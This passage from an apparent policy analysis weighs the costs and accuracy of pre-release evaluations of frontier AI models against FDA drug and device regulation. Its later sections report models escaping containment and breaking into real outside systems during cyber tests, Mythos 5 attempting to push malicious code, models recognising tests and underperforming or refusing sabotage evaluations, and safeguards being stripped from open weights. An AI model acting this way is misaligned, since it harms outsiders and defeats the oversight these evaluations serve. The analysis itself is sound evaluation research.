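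The main limitation is that Stern studied only devices that the FDA approved and that companies didn't later withdraw for safety reasons. The data leave out firms that gave up before approval and dangerous devices that a long review caught. Stern acknowledged this and made no claim about how much safety is worth giving up for faster approval.

Besides the expense of the review, delay shortens the time a company can sell its product without competition, because a patent runs from the date of filing. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* describes an economic model of this effect under Europe's newer, stricter device rules. In the model, giving the riskiest devices up to three more years of protection would increase development aimed at the European market by about 13%. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, but until 2026 most of the evidence that the European rules reduced innovation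 came from what companies themselves reported.

### Whether lighter review leads to more harm

If approval prevents serious harm, relaxing it should increase injuries. Rogers found no consistent change in serious injuries and deaths after types of device moved from Class III to Class II, although the preferred comparison suggests that hospitalisations may have risen. Hospitalisations fell by 61% to 71% after moves from Class II to Class I. Deaths seem to have fallen too, but they averaged only 0.2 a year per type of device before the move.

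Rogers attributes the improvement to lawsuits. During most of the period, makers of Class II devices could cite FDA clearance as a defence in court, and they lost that defence when a device moved to Class I. Larger firms, which had more to lose, improved safety more than small firms did, and more of the claims against small firms ended in bankruptcy. In 2015 the FDA relaxed the rules for a group of devices whose makers had already lost the defence, and safety didn't improve. This fits the explanation well, because the change increased competition but not liability.

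The number of injury reports depends on how many people use a device and how carefully its maker reports problems. Injuries per procedure also fell for the 15 device types with relaxed rules that Rogers could link to medical procedures. The FDA relaxes the rules only for devices it already considers fairly safe, and Rogers accepts that the results apply only to those.

The effect on safety also depends on the technology's age. Rogers estimates that moving a type of device from Class III to Class II makes it no less safe once the type has existed for about 30 years. For moves from Class II to Class I, that age is about 63 years. Newer types tend to become less safe after such a move because people are still discovering how they fail.

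Comparisons between Europe and the United States provide less evidence about harm. Grennan and Town cite reports by the Boston Consulting Group, which found no difference in recalls for devices sold in both places. But those devices had passed the stricter American test, so the comparison leaves out devices that failed it. The FDA responded by citing 12 devices that Europe had approved but it had not, four of which had caused significant harm. The FDA chose these cases, so they don't show how common such harm was.

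### How much testing is worth its cost

Peltzman judged that the 1962 amendments did more harm than good. Reason reports that he estimated the net cost at $300 million to $400 million a year, from illness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented. Grennan and Town point out that Peltzman didn't estimate how much testing would be best. They do so in their own study, and they reach a much more favourable view of the FDA.

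They first established that doctors value the results of large trials. Some stents went on sale in Europe while their makers were running the trials needed for American approval. European doctors' use of these stents increased and became steadier over time. Neither happened with stents that weren't in American trials, even though doctors were initially about as uncertain about them. Doctors learned almost nothing from ordinary use, because nobody systematically recorded which stents led to which outcomes.

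Grennan and Town then used a model to weigh the value of this information against the delay and expense of longer trials. Each extra month of trials delays a stent by a month and costs its maker $1.6 million. In the model, the best policy was to require trials 16 or 17 months longer than Europe did, which is close to what the United States required. If Europe had adopted this policy, total surplus (the combined gain to patients, hospitals and manufacturers) would have risen by 3.9% to 6.3%. The gain falls to 1.0% to 2.7% when the model includes what Europeans already learn from American trials.

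The lower end of each range assumes that companies drop a stent if they don't expect its profits to cover the trials. With 12 extra months of testing, 32 new stents would then enter the European market over ten years, compared with 76 if testing delayed stents but companies dropped none. Society still gains, because companies tend to drop the weakest stents first and doctors use the others with more confidence.

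The table shows how the result changes when companies can drop out and one assumption at a time differs from the estimate.

| Assumption | Best extra trial time (months) | Gain in total surplus |
|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 16 | 3.9% |
| Trials cost five times as much | 0 | 0% |
| Quality of new stents half as uncertain | 0 | 0% |
| Quality of new stents twice as uncertain | 18 | 10.2% |
| Trials one fifth as informative per month | 0 | 0% |
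| Trials five times as informative per month | 9 | 12.6% |

More informative trials raise welfare if their cost stays the same, as in the theory of costly screening. Very informative trials can also be shorter.

Learning from a product's use after sale can replace some pre-sale testing. If hospitals could learn as much from ordinary use as from trials, at no extra cost, the best policy would require no trials beyond Europe's existing ones. Total surplus would be up to 18% higher than with the best policy based on pre-sale trials alone.

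The study's biggest gap is that it takes the set of inventions as given, which Grennan and Town acknowledge. Strict testing could also discourage companies from inventing stents, and the increase in patents that Rogers found suggests that this effect can be large. The two studies are still compatible, because stents were a fairly new technology whose quality varied widely, while Rogers's evidence favours lighter review mainly for device types that doctors have used for decades.

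A regulator also has to decide how strong the evidence must be. American drug trials usually allow a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug will pass. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) instead set the allowed chance for each disease to minimise the expected harm from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones. In an earlier version of the paper, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated that the best figure is 27.9% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% for prostate cancer.

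The calculation comes down to a simple rule. Let c₁ be the harm per patient from approving an ineffective drug with side effects, and c₂ the harm per patient from rejecting an effective one. Once the trial is over, the regulator should approve the drug if

probability that the drug works > c₁/(c₁ + c₂).

Montazerhodjat and Lo measured harm on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). They set the harm of approving an ineffective drug at 0.07 for every disease, and the harm of rejecting an effective one at 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. With these values, the regulator should approve a drug if its chance of working is above about 9% for pancreatic cancer or 58% for prostate cancer.

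The acceptable error rate depends heavily on how likely the regulator thinks a drug is to work before the trial. The calculations assume a 50% chance. Raising this to 60% for pancreatic cancer increases the acceptable error rate from 27.9% to 51.2%, partly because the best trial also becomes smaller. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that the FDA could base its starting estimate on the confidential data it sees, and that a panel including patients could advise on how harmful each kind of mistake is. They don't consider how companies would respond to a lower standard of proof, which might encourage companies to submit weaker drugs and so reduce the chance that a typical candidate works.

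The United States may adopt some of this approach. *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials* (2026) reports that the FDA has issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine a trial's results with earlier evidence. But the agency could use these methods without setting a different standard for each disease.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The most important difference between medical products and frontier models is who suffers the harm. A drug or stent trial measures effects on the patients who will use the product, so doctors can act on the results even if no regulator does. The gains Grennan and Town found come largely from such choices. Evaluations of frontier models mainly test for harm to people other than the user, and telling users about a dangerous ability doesn't prevent that harm. A criminal who learns that a model is good at breaking into networks has more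 reason to use it. The gains from the stent trials therefore apply to tests of whether a model is reliable or useful to its customers. A test for dangerous abilities is beneficial only if someone then adds safeguards or restricts the release.

Lawsuits are also less likely to replace testing for AI models than for medical devices. A patient with a faulty implant usually knows who made it, but the victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used, if any. A large enough attack could also cause more damage than the developer could pay for.

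Testing times for stents don't carry over to frontier models. A stent can stay on sale for years, but Zhang and colleagues found that a typical frontier model loses nearly all of its revenue share within a year, so 16 extra months of testing would outlast its commercial life. If the stent results apply, they favour tests that give more information per week over longer tests.

Developers can also change a model after release. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add a filter or withdraw the model within hours, while surgeons can't easily replace thousands of implanted stents. The company can also monitor how people use the model, which is the kind of learning after sale that Grennan and Town found valuable. Both abilities strengthen the case for shorter tests when the likely harms are small and easy to notice. They do little to prevent harms that are severe the first time they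 happen, or harms from models whose weights people have already downloaded. Updates also create a problem, because the version customers use may no longer be the one that passed the test.

Rogers's findings on entry have limited relevance to frontier AI, which has few developers. Most of the growth came from small, inexperienced firms, and few such firms could afford to train a frontier model even if testing were free. The findings are more relevant to companies that adapt existing models, for which a testing fee can exceed all other costs. *Certified Safe* counts the small number of frontier models as an advantage, because a regulator would have few to review. But regulators and developers would also get less practice, so they may take longer to work out what a good application contains.

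*Certified Safe* uses aircraft certification as its main example and cites American commercial aviation's record of two deaths between 2010 and 2024, despite more than ten million flights a year. That record doesn't show how much of the safety is due to certification, or how many aircraft designs certification discouraged. Airlines also have their own strong reasons to avoid crashes, which kill their customers and destroy their property.

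Rogers's finding that older products need less review doesn't apply directly to frontier models, which are new by definition, but it might apply to a level of capability. If many models with similar abilities had been in public use for a long time without serious harm, a regulator could reasonably test the next one less. Nobody knows how long that period would need to be for AI, and Rogers's estimates of 30 and 63 years for devices can't be carried over.

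The evidence on unclear rules is the most applicable to AI models, because it concerns the approval process more than the product. Stern's results suggest that the secrecy of the US framework for testing models' cyberattack abilities will slow the first developers to go through the process and deter those with the least money. A regulator can't reveal everything about its tests, because a developer could train a model to do well on published questions, which isn't possible with a drug. But it could still publish the deadlines, the documents it needs and the consequences of each result.

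The reasoning behind Isakov and colleagues' rule also applies to AI models, provided the harm to outsiders is counted in full. If releasing a dangerous model would do 99 times as much harm as holding back a safe one, the regulator should release a model only if the chance that it is dangerous is below 1%. The regulator could accept a higher chance for a model that could do less damage, so a single standard for all frontier models would be too strict for some and too lax for others. To apply the rule, the regulator must estimate the chance that a model is dangerous even though it passed a test. Drug regulators can base this estimate on decades of trials, but AI regulators have only a few years of evaluations.

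## What it costs to evaluate a frontier model

In Del Prato and Zacchia's model, a firm that goes ahead pays a fixed activation cost, f_b, which can rise with the accuracy of the screening. For a frontier model, an evaluation gate can add to this cost in three ways: the tests cost money, a bad result may lead the developer to build new safeguards, and the developer may lose sales while it waits. The cost of testing is the best documented of the three and, for a large developer, probably the smallest.

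### Running a model through a test

The cheapest kind of test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring the answers. Once a benchmark exists, the main expense is the computing power the model uses, so the price depends heavily on the model. *EarthVerse* (2026), an earth science benchmark, cost $3,272 to run on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and $43 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

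Difficult tasks cost more. *AutoformBench* (2026) tests whether models can translate advanced mathematics into a language that a computer can check. Running its 341 tasks on nine models cost $125,606, or about $14,000 per model. Failed attempts used 62% of the money, and over half went on 125 tasks that at most one model could solve. *AutoformBench* doesn't test for dangerous abilities, but tests that do probably have the same problem, since they also need tasks at the limit of what models can do.

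Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects prices for tests of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a research project, spent about $40,000 to run nine models once through nine benchmarks. One run is weak evidence, because an agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Performance on a customer-service benchmark was 60% on a single run but 25% when measured by consistency over eight runs. Running the whole leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000.

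These repeats give a rough idea of how f_b rises with accuracy. Suppose half of the variation in models' single-run scores is random. Then the correlation between a model's score on a single run and its true average score, which corresponds to ρ in the theory, is 0.71. Averaging eight runs raises it to 0.94, and reaching 0.99 takes about 49 runs. Perfect accuracy would take infinitely many runs, but it has a finite cost in Del Prato and Zacchia's calibration. More runs also can't correct a test that measures the wrong thing.

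Tests in which a model answers each question once can be far cheaper. Researchers have cut the computing these tests need by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. For agent tests, they have cut it by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. A ranking is also less useful for a release decision that depends on whether one model is above a fixed threshold. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the overall cost of benchmarking is rising even though the cost of running models is falling, because newer models are larger and write out much longer reasoning.

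### Human studies and calendar time

Studies with human participants cost much more. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus. They randomly divided 153 people into a group with access to AI models and a group with only the internet. Each group had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

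METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, puts the cost of this trial at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. The trial also occupied a team of four for more than a year. METR puts the cost of two leading biology benchmarks at $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Evaluators can reuse a benchmark, but METR notes that models outperform experts on most benchmarks within months, after which those benchmarks can no longer help to rule out danger.

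Most of the trial's cost was fixed, so adding another AI model would have cost little once the participants were in place. This makes such studies suitable for joint funding. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes in *Latest from the FMF* one large laboratory study that it is funding with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics.

Human trials can take too long to finish before a model's release. Developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, and four new frontier models came out while the biology trial was running. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, warns that just planning and running such a study can take months. METR therefore proposes testing each model with benchmarks before release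 and running human trials separately, perhaps twice a year, to check whether the benchmarks are reliable. This would work only if developers could still tighten a released model's safeguards after a bad result.

Outside testers rarely get access to a model more than a few weeks before launch, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). That is enough time for some tests. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute took about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, and released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. But establishing that there is no way past a safeguard takes much longer than finding one. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design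 new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed.

### What governments spend

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated in May 2026 that CAISI had about $15 million for the year, including $10 million from Congress and part of a loan from another government fund. By November the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and had no permanent leader. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) puts its annual allocation at $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

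The British figure is consistent with the AI Security Institute's published funding. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports £240 million for the institute as part of a £2 billion AI plan, which Highways Magazine says runs from 2026–27 to 2029–30. Spread evenly over those four years, the £240 million comes to £60 million a year, or about $80 million. In October the government added £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The institute has more than 100 technical staff.

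Several groups want the American centre to be closer to that size. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) argues that mandatory vetting of frontier models would require at least $100 million a year. The Federation of American Scientists proposes an enlarged centre with its own high-security computing in *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*.

| Evaluator or proposal | Annual budget |
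|---|---|
| CAISI, 2026 | About $15 million |
| CAISI, White House request for 2027 | $27 million |
| IFP, minimal version | $26 million |
| IFP, version able to do all its assigned work | $84 million |
| Sexton | At least $100 million |
| Federation of American Scientists | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up |
| UK AI Security Institute, before the October increase | About $80 million |

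In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill that would give CAISI a permanent legal basis and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

Most of this money would pay for people. IFP budgets about $350,000 a year for each technical employee, including overheads. Its computing budget is only 8% of staff and overhead costs, or just under $6 million in the $84 million version. Developing tests and standards accounts for $24.6 million of the total, against $13.7 million for running the tests and monitoring the industry. IFP expects the tests to last many years before they need major updates. METR's experience with biology benchmarks suggests that this is optimistic. If so, the development cost would recur.

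CAISI completed its first 40 or so evaluations in about two years. At 20 a year, its $15 million annual budget works out to $750,000 per evaluation, although the budget also covers its other work. Developers don't pay this, but it still counts in the welfare calculation because the specialists who run the evaluations could have been doing something else.

### Safeguards and delay

A test can also lead to spending on safeguards. METR estimates that teams of software engineers probably needed months to build the recent filters that block help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. At IFP's rate, five engineers would cost $0.4 million for three months, and 20 would cost $3.5 million for six months. AI companies pay much more than governments do, so a reasonable upper estimate is three times the higher figure, or $10.5 million.

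For as long as a filter is in use, it will also sometimes refuse legitimate scientific questions. METR recommends that developers build safeguards before a test shows they are needed. This would give developers time to reduce these wrong refusals and make a bad result less likely to delay the release.

Only part of this spending is a cost of the gate, because a careful developer would have built some of the safeguards anyway. The safeguards themselves reduce the harm, so the gate contributes only through the extra ones that developers build because of it, including any prompted by a false alarm.

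Delay costs a developer money even if the model passes every test. The 30-day access period in the US executive order, for example, is long compared with the commercial life of a frontier model.

### Testing and a 30-day wait compared with training and revenue

Zhang and colleagues estimate that training a frontier model costs $100 million to $1 billion. They calculate that repaying this would take sales of $25 million to $250 million a month, which leaves $18 million to $183 million after the cost of running the model.

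A low estimate of the cost of testing one model is about $56,000, which covers running the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's nine benchmarks eight times (about $36,000) and employing one specialist for three weeks (about $20,000). A high estimate is $6.7 million, which covers running nine benchmarks as expensive as *AutoformBench* eight times each ($1 million), developing a new biology benchmark ($2.9 million), running a new laboratory trial ($1.9 million) and employing ten specialists for three months ($0.9 million).

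The cost of waiting depends on what rivals do. If they release on schedule and the model still becomes obsolete on the same date, a developer that waits a month loses a month of sales. If every developer waits, the sales may just come a month later. At an interest rate of 10% a year, recovering the training cost a month late costs the developer about 0.8% of that amount.

| | Model that cost $100 million to train | Model that cost $1 billion to train |
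|---|---|---|
| Monthly sales needed to break even | $25 million | $250 million |
| Testing | $0.06–6.7 million | $0.06–6.7 million |
| New safeguards | $0.4–10.5 million | $0.4–10.5 million |
| 30-day wait | $0.8–18 million | $8–183 million |

Testing costs at most 7% of the training cost for the cheaper model and 0.7% for the more expensive one. Hugging Face gives a lower range for training costs, $50 million to $100 million, and an expensive evaluation would add 13% to a training cost of $50 million. The month-long wait can cost as much as 18% of the training cost for either model, and more if the model's sales are well above the break-even rate. The wait may cost nothing if the developer would have spent the month testing or building safeguards anyway.

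The developer's lost sales are only a rough measure of society's loss, because rivals gain some of those sales and customers go without the new model for a month.

At the highest estimates, testing, safeguards and delay together add 35% to the cost of the cheaper model and 20% to the cost of the more expensive one. In Del Prato and Zacchia's calibration, greater accuracy reduced welfare only after the activation cost had risen by more than three quarters. The comparison is only suggestive, but it gives little reason to think that the price of the tests alone could make accurate evaluation harmful at the frontier. A long delay is a more plausible cause of harm.

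### Which developers the cost deters

A 30-day wait costs more for a developer with larger sales, so it works more like a tax on revenue than a fixed cost. A test, however, can cost the same whatever the model earns. For a company that adapts an open model for $1 million, the $6.7 million evaluation would multiply total costs by nearly eight, while the $56,000 one would add only 6%. Most such companies could afford basic benchmarks but not a laboratory trial, so requiring the same tests of everyone would deter many more small developers than large ones.

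Existing rules avoid much of this problem, because the European and Californian laws exempt smaller models from their strictest requirements and government testers pay for their own work. But developers still have to provide staff time. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) propose giving outside evaluators access similar to employees', and acknowledge that hosting them can slow or displace other work. Standard contracts and a dedicated coordinator would reduce the burden, but a company with ten engineers would still find it harder to spare one than a company with thousands.

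Joint studies could lower the cost without making tests less accurate. If five developers split the cost of the $1.9 million biology trial equally, each would pay $380,000, plus the small cost of including its own model. This kind of change raised welfare most in Del Prato and Zacchia's calibration.

High prices also deter independent evaluators. One full run of PaperBench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce published research, costs about $9,500. Hugging Face calculates that comparing six models with three runs each would cost more than $150,000, which few university groups could pay. METR uses model access and computing power that AI companies have provided. As tests get more expensive, the public has to rely more on results from developers and from evaluators that depend on developers' help.

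### When models have to queue

SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) quotes a security executive, Diana Kelley, who warns against letting government review of new models become a bottleneck. Queues can grow quickly when evaluators are busy almost all the time, because they can't use quiet weeks to evaluate models that haven't arrived yet.

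Suppose a single team takes exactly three weeks to test each model, and models arrive at random. If 14 arrive in a typical year, the team is busy about 80% of the time, and the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of six weeks before testing starts. With just under 16 models a year, the team is busy 90% of the time and the average wait is 13.5 weeks. Adding about two models a year therefore more than doubles the average wait for everyone. The tax in Del Prato and Zacchia's July version is meant to correct this congestion.

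Hiring a second team would also solve the problem, cutting the average wait to less than a week at just under 16 models a year. The ten extra specialists would cost $3.5 million a year at IFP's rate. They would save about 200 weeks of waiting across all the models, worth roughly $37 million a year to developers even at the lowest monthly figure in the table above. Underfunding compulsory evaluation would therefore be a poor way to save money.

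Specialists are harder to find than to pay for. METR says the main barrier to running more trials is a shortage of talented people, especially those who can organise large studies. The British institute pays up to £145,000 a year below senior level, and The Star reports that many of its staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay at AI companies. Even a large budget increase would therefore take time to shorten a queue of models awaiting evaluation.

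Testing is voluntary in the United States, so a developer doesn't have to wait for it before releasing a model. If CAISI has too many models to test, it will probably test some of them less thoroughly or not at all before release. The backlog would then make pre-release evaluation less accurate instead of delaying releases, possibly without anyone outside the process noticing.

### Harm from the tests themselves

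Testing can also harm outsiders. To measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, testers let it attack computers, sometimes with its safeguards reduced. This is safe only if the model can't reach any real targets. Charnock and colleagues describe how, in July 2026, OpenAI's models got around limits on their internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download.

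Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four similar incidents, in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the models' instructions described the setting as a simulation, but that a setup mistake had connected them to the internet.

Such incidents are costly for the victims, who have to repair their systems, and for the developers. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, sent evaluators to OpenAI's offices for six days to investigate the July attack. They had so much material to analyse that they had to leave a large part of it to AI agents, which were often unreliable. In November, California sued OpenAI over the attack (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*,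 2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links Britain's extra spending to growing concern after the incidents at both companies.

Evaluation gates cause only part of this harm. Developers also measure hacking ability for their own research, and would run some of the same tests even if no government or safety policy called for them.

Containment now makes cybersecurity tests more expensive because testers have to check that the test network is closed, watch the model while it works and be ready to shut it down. The closest public figure for this cost is from the Federation of American Scientists, which puts setting up an enlarged centre at $155 million to $275 million, including high-security computing and much else. Spread over ten years, that would be $15.5 million to $27.5 million a year, more than CAISI's entire budget for 2026.

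In the earlier example of gates A and B, gate A cost 1 for each of 20 models and was worth having if a dangerous model would do more than 75 of harm. Suppose that each test also has a 1% chance of doing 50 of harm to outsiders. This adds 10 to the expected cost of testing all the models, so the gate is worth having only if a dangerous model would do more than about 92 of harm. If containment costs 0.2 per model and cuts the chance of an accident to 0.1%, that threshold falls to about 83.

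## How accurate evaluations of frontier models are

The example of gates A and B assumed that everyone knew each gate's error rates. No such rates exist for decisions to release real frontier models. Researchers have instead studied the separate reasons a test can go wrong, and for most of these it is possible to tell whether they cause false alarms, misses or both.

### Why nobody can compute the error rates

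Counting false alarms requires knowing which of the withheld models were safe. As long as OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody can observe what the public would have done with it. The same problem arises when a developer releases a model with extra safeguards. If no harm follows, the safeguards may have worked, or the model may have been harmless without them.

Misses are easier to observe, because a dangerous model that gets through may do visible harm. But the harm may come late or be hard to trace to a particular model. When the danger is a rare catastrophe, a few years without one are also weak evidence that evaluations missed nothing. If each dangerous model had a 5% chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe, 86% would go three years without doing so.

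Researchers can measure an evaluation's error rates on models in which they have planted a flaw. Those rates apply to other models only if natural flaws are about as easy to find as planted ones.

After some of its models broke into real systems during cyber tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of past tests and found three incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a fourth because it left out the set of transcripts containing it. The company noticed this only while gathering material for METR. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Missing one of four incidents doesn't establish a 25% miss rate, because the sample is small and nobody can count incidents that both searches missed.

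### What a test draws out of a model

A model may fail a task because it can't do it, or because the testers didn't give it the right tools, instructions or computing power. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation, and poor elicitation leads testers to miss abilities the model has. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations, argues that if a claim about a model's abilities leaves out these test conditions, it is only a claim about one way of testing the model.

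Evaluation results on long tasks depend heavily on how much computing power the model may use. The AI Security Institute found that raising this limit changes an AI agent's measured ability, and even how fast the best models seem to be improving. In the institute's cyber tests of Mythos Preview, performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, according to a summary of *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). An attacker who uses more computing power than the testers did may therefore get better performance from the model.

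A test can also be too easy. When METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5 before its release in June, it used 38 of its hardest software tasks to quickly estimate an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved, and METR could not establish an upper limit. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

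A test can be inconclusive because the model refuses to do it. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage, but some of the models often refused the tasks, and a refusal doesn't show how the model would behave if it took part. Models can also cheat or deliberately underperform, which makes their scores misleading.

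### Whether scores predict harm

Even an accurate score is useful only if it predicts what people could do with the model. In biology, researchers have studied this on computers and in a laboratory, and got very different results.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI models raised beginners' accuracy on difficult biology questions from about 5% to over 17%. In the eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, beginners had to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). Anyone deciding whether to release the models would have judged them much more dangerous based on the first study than based on the trial.

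But the trial doesn't show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is compatible with anything from a large reduction in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase. People with AI models also did better at growing cells (69% against 55%), and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

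*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) found that bad advice from the models was part of the reason the AI group did badly at assembling DNA. The original analysis had suggested that the main obstacle was practical skill, because only 12 of the 56 participants it counted as having chosen the right materials succeeded. But the participants' notebooks showed that many had requested the right DNA fragments along with wrong ones and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right fragments and the right method, so up to 41% of those who could have succeeded did so. 2026 models no longer make several of the earlier models' mistakes, so using the 2025 trial to clear a 2026 model for release could easily mean missing a danger.

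Cyber tests can overstate a model's abilities. The practice networks used to test Mythos Preview had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't prove that the model could break into a well-defended company. It is better evidence that the model could break into a small firm with no security staff.

### Variation between runs

Single runs are as unreliable for measuring behaviour as they are for measuring ability. In the UK cyber test that led to the July incident, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If the risk was the same in every run, a single run would have had a 79% chance of showing no such action, and ten runs a 10% chance. Even 43 runs only narrow the true rate to somewhere between about 11%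 and 35%.

Detecting rare behaviour takes far more runs. If a model behaves well in all of n independent runs, testers can be 95% confident only that its rate of bad behaviour is below about 3/n. A hundred clean runs therefore rule out only rates above about 3%. A model that misbehaved once in 10,000 tasks would almost certainly pass such a test, yet it would misbehave about 100 times a day if customers gave it a million tasks a day.

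### When models recognise a test

If a model can detect that it is being tested, its behaviour in the test may be a poor guide to its behaviour after release. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records of AI sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and measured how well they could distinguish the two. Each model's score was how often it would rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. The models scored between 76% and 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of the three closed developers did best.

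Models' ability to recognize tests is hard to measure. Asking every model the same questions understated the score by up to eight percentage points, because different models responded best to different wordings. Counting how often models mention a test can also understate this ability. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it studied distinguished test prompts from real ones in their internal calculations, whatever they wrote.

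Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which models behaved covertly more often when researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, and less often when they added such reasoning. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study that found models' statements about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. The effect probably varies with the model and the type of behaviour.

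In October, the AI Security Institute published its investigation of the July incident, in which Mythos 5 had tried to insert malicious code into a real software project. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone who had nothing to do with the challenge.

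| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Anthropic's newer models look far safer than Mythos 5, but they suspected much more often that their behaviour was being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore couldn't tell how much of the improvement was real. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of the test.

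GPT-6 Astra's result of 32%, by contrast, may be an overestimate. In 89% of its runs, it stated that its tool results were fabricated, and a model that has concluded that nobody real can suffer may attack more readily than it would outside a simulation. GPT-5.5 scored zero, but the main reason it gave for holding back was a practical obstacle, so it might attack if attacking were easier.

Järviniemi and colleagues also replayed the original incident with simulated tools. They edited Mythos 5's notes on its earlier work, adding facts that indicated its target was a real person. With about four such facts, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. But when it simply carried on with the task, it attacked in every run, even with 16 added facts. An explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. Five other models also frequently attacked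 in situations where they said that an attack would harm real people, so a test that only questioned these models would have missed the danger.

Realism makes these tests more accurate but also more dangerous. The July test revealed the behaviour partly because the model had access to the real internet, which also meant it could affect real people. Simulations protect outsiders, but models may recognise that they are in one.

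### Safeguards after release

A developer may pass a dangerous model because its safeguards worked during testing. That decision counts as a miss if users later get around the safeguards. The risk is greatest for open models, because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) measured how much dangerous capability safeguards hide in two families of open models, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5. For versions of each model with and without safeguards, it multiplied how often the model answered dangerous questions by its accuracy on harmless questions that call for similar knowledge. In both families, the difference between the two versions was larger for bigger models.

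For example, suppose safeguards cut the share of dangerous questions a model will answer from 95% to 5%. For a small model with 30% accuracy, the measure falls from 0.29 to 0.02. For a large model with 80% accuracy, it falls from 0.76 to 0.04. The two models look almost equally safe with their safeguards on, but the large one is much more dangerous without them. The study covered only two model families with fairly basic safeguards, and models may be less accurate on dangerous questions than on the harmless ones the study used instead.

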